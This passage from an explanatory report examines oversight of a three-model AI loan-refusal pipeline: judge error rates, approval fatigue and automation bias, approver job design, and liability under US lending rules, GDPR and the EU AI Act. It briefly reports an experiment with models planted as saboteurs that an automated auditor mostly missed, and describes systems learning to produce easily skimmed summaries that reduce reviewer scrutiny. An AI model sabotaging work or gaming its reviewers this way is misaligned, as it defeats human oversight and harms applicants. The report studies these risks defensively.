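A second judge can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently and reviews only the 575 flags, it will confirm 64 of the real cases and about 25 of the harmless ones. About 72% of the remaining flags will then be correct, but the pipeline will have missed 36 real cases instead of 20. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because models often share mistakes. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 248 would remain.

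Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they could test are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The arithmetic supports the claim about estimation if the error rates are accurate, since calibration would turn this judge's flag rate of 5.75% into the correct estimate of 1%. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the actual rate in use is 6%, the judge will flag 6.74% of the transcripts, and an analyst who still assumes 5% will estimate that 2.3% involve misconduct, more than twice the true figure.

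### Why a human approver may not close the gap

The flags usually go to a person next. At ten minutes each, 575 flags would take 96 hours to read, and six out of seven would be false alarms. The person may start to expect every flag to be false.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The problem includes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. It also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation seen before forming one's own view.

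A loan officer who opens the courier's file and sees a refusal that both a judge and an approver have passed has three reasons to agree before reading any bank statements. The agreement among the three models could reassure the officer even if they all tend to miss the same errors.

The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. In one, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced programmers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts from a clinical computer system as the number of alerts grew, especially repeated ones. Tired clinicians who reject warnings and tired approvers who accept requests are both doing whatever lets the work continue.

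Skills may fade over a longer period. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine handles more of the work, so they are least prepared when it fails. An officer who has spent two years only approving letters may no longer be good at judging whether irregular deposits amount to a steady income.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train a system on approvals as evidence of good work, it can learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes reviewers even less likely to read carefully. The bank's retraining loop has this weakness if it uses letters that officers approved without reading.

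They think better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because people rarely examine each detail, and an explanation can be wrong or act as an anchor itself. They also doubt that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, because approving a series of actions takes more sustained attention than judging a search result.

Much of their evidence comes from self-reports or other kinds of automation, and none of it measures loan officers checking letters. A letter is also far easier to review than an agent's long series of actions. Human review can help a great deal when the sample is well chosen. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone identified only one of three models that researchers had set up as saboteurs. A person who read some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour supplied the evidence needed to catch the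 other two.

The number of decisions sent to people therefore matters as much as whether anyone reviews them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends more decisions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that sends fewer. Suppose an officer who reads all 575 flags catches half of the 80 real cases, which is 40. If the officer instead reads only the 100 most suspicious flags, which contain 50 of the real cases, and catches 90% of those, the officer catches 45. This works only if the ranking is good, and the 30 real cases outside the top 100 get no human review.

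According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people, and both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. A bank needs to define "higher-impact" carefully, because refusing a $12,000 loan matters little to the bank but may decide whether the courier can work.

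### Designing the approver's job

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to how organisations manage the people who use it. Several would fit the loan pipeline.

- **Decide first.** The officer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the models' recommendation. This prevents anchoring, and the record shows how often the models changed the officer's mind.
- **Ask a specific question.** Before releasing a refusal, the officer must answer a prompt such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" For the courier, the answer might be that income requires an employer, which is easier to challenge than the whole letter.
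- **Let programs do the mechanical checks.** A program can confirm that every figure in the letter appears in the file, which leaves the officer more time for matters of judgement.
- **Plant known errors.** The bank mixes faulty letters into the officer's queue and counts how many the officer catches. Missed ones can trigger a break, a change of task or more training.
- **Watch for hurried approval.** Review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for complicated files, suggest that the officer has stopped reading closely.
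- **Protect skills and attention.** Officers regularly decide some applications without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Separate the roles.** The person who approves letters should not benefit from approving them, and should not have a target for how many to release.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many an officer catches, but a useful estimate takes many of them. If an officer catches 45 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about ±8 points. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were for the classifier that searched failure logs. The bank would have to remove every planted letter before it reached a customer.

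These measures have drawbacks. When officers decide first, they lose much of the time the models were supposed to save, so a bank might require this only for refusals or for a random sample. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring officers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reading carefully. For example, an officer could leave each file open for longer. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They propose combining several measures but have not tested the combination.

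### Who must answer for the refusal

It can be easier to decide who is legally accountable than to find the faulty component, because many rules assign duties to an organisation in advance. Medsker and Virmani (2026) are more pessimistic in *The accountability vacuum*, arguing that responsibility disperses because no single party controls every link in the chain, systems act faster than people can intervene, and existing law is designed for human decisions made one after another. Their argument explains why it can be hard to prove who caused a harm, but it applies less well to the duty to explain a loan refusal, which lending law places on the lender.

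Suppose the bank uses models from three suppliers. The first model drafts the refusal to the courier, the second judges it acceptable, and the third approves its release.

In the United States, the courier's claim is against the bank. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or explain the applicant's right to request them. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so neither "our approver released the letter" nor a fluent reason unrelated to the result would be enough. The bank must also keep the information it used to evaluate the application, generally for 25 months, or 12 months for business credit. This probably includes much of the trace.

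US bank regulators take a similar approach to suppliers. In joint guidance from 2023, they state that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to comply with the law. The three suppliers may owe the bank something under their contracts, but the bank must still answer to the courier itself.

### Bank model-risk guidance

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued influential guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered the risks of quantitative models in general and was written long before banks had language models. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get changes made. A judge model might contribute to such a challenge, but it has no authority in the bank to require changes.

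The guidance also called for banks to validate products they buy from suppliers, and to consider risk across models as well as in each one. It listed reliance on common data, assumptions or methods as a source of this combined risk. In the courier's case, three satisfactory validation reports would not show how often all three models misread self-employed income, which is the most important question. Someone at the bank has to test the complete pipeline, because no supplier controls the other two models.

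This kind of guidance sets out what supervisors expect but does not give the courier a right to sue. Regulators can also replace it without new legislation, so a bank must check which version applies and whether it covers language models.

### European data-protection law

If the courier lived in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, would already cover the refusal. The bank would be the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A supplier that processes the file only on the bank's instructions would normally be a "processor", which has its own duties but is less answerable to the courier.

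Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Having three models approve a decision instead of one does not make it less automated. The bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The courier could then point out the 26 months of deposits to someone able to act on them.

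A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an officer approves it. European data-protection regulators have said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who approves hundreds of letters without reading them might not meet that standard. Approval fatigue could therefore also be a legal problem, and records of very short review times might be used as evidence against the bank.

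In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another possible defence in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. A supplier that runs its own scoring service might therefore have obligations to the courier too, if the bank nearly always follows its result. In February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It held that a complex formula alone is not enough, so a raw trace from three models could also be inadequate.

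In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a bank needs to check which version is in force when it makes a decision.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties specific to AI systems, but the ones most relevant to the courier do not apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 under an amendment adopted in May 2026. Most of the Act's other rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

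Under the Act, a provider develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system. The main duties below come from the text published in 2024, which a bank should read together with the 2026 amendment.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for the courier's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | The log should cover all three models, because the approver's entry alone would not show the missed deposits |
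| Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Provider | An officer needs the file and a working way to hold the letter |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | Logs that exist only on a supplier's servers may be out of the bank's control |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Deployer | The officer must be able to reverse the refusal |
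| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Deployer | The bank should consider which groups the pipeline might wrongly refuse |

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a three-year loan, since an applicant may learn much later that other people with similar files were approved. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role, unless other EU law already provides that right.

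A bank that builds the pipeline itself would probably be both provider and deployer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use. The bank would do this if it turned three general assistants into a system for judging creditworthiness. The assistants' suppliers would still have separate duties as makers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025 and include giving technical information to companies that build on the models.

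Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses, in principle, much of the problem of human overseers trusting AI too much, because it requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but pay little attention to whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Technical standards might eventually fill in the details, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

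Medsker and Virmani see the delay as a retreat from accountability at a time when companies are deploying more agents. Raposo (2026), by contrast, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly postponed them without fixing them. The delay matters less for the courier than either view might suggest, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions already apply.

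### Dividing responsibility among three suppliers

Compensation is harder to obtain than an explanation. Under the GDPR, a person can claim damages from a controller for harm caused by a breach, but a wrong decision is not always a breach. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for claimants to prove that an AI system caused their loss, but Medsker and Virmani report that it has been withdrawn.

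If the bank compensates the courier, it may try to recover the money from its suppliers. Each supplier could reply that its model performed as promised. The first might say that a draft was not meant to be final, the second that the bank's two rules did not mention self-employed income, and the third that the judge had already passed the letter. All three replies could be true. Identifying a faulty model may not settle the dispute either, because correcting any one of the three might have saved the loan.

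The bank can prevent some of these disputes with contracts that require each supplier to identify the exact model version behind every output, give notice before changing the model, and provide logs and help when something goes wrong. The bank should also keep its own copy of every input and output, because a supplier may delete its records or go out of business.

Different people at the bank need to answer for different parts of the process. A lending executive could be responsible for the decision to use the pipeline, including the rule that the judge applies to income. A validation team that didn't build the system could test all three models together and have the power to suspend them. A complaints officer could review individual refusals, with access to the original file and the authority to approve the loan. If one manager held all three jobs and had a cost-cutting target, the bank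 would have named a responsible person but removed most of the challenge that the guidance calls for.

The refusal letter should give the complaints officer's contact details and explain how to submit missing evidence. The officer should read the bank statements before opening the trace, so that the appeal does not start from the three models' agreement.
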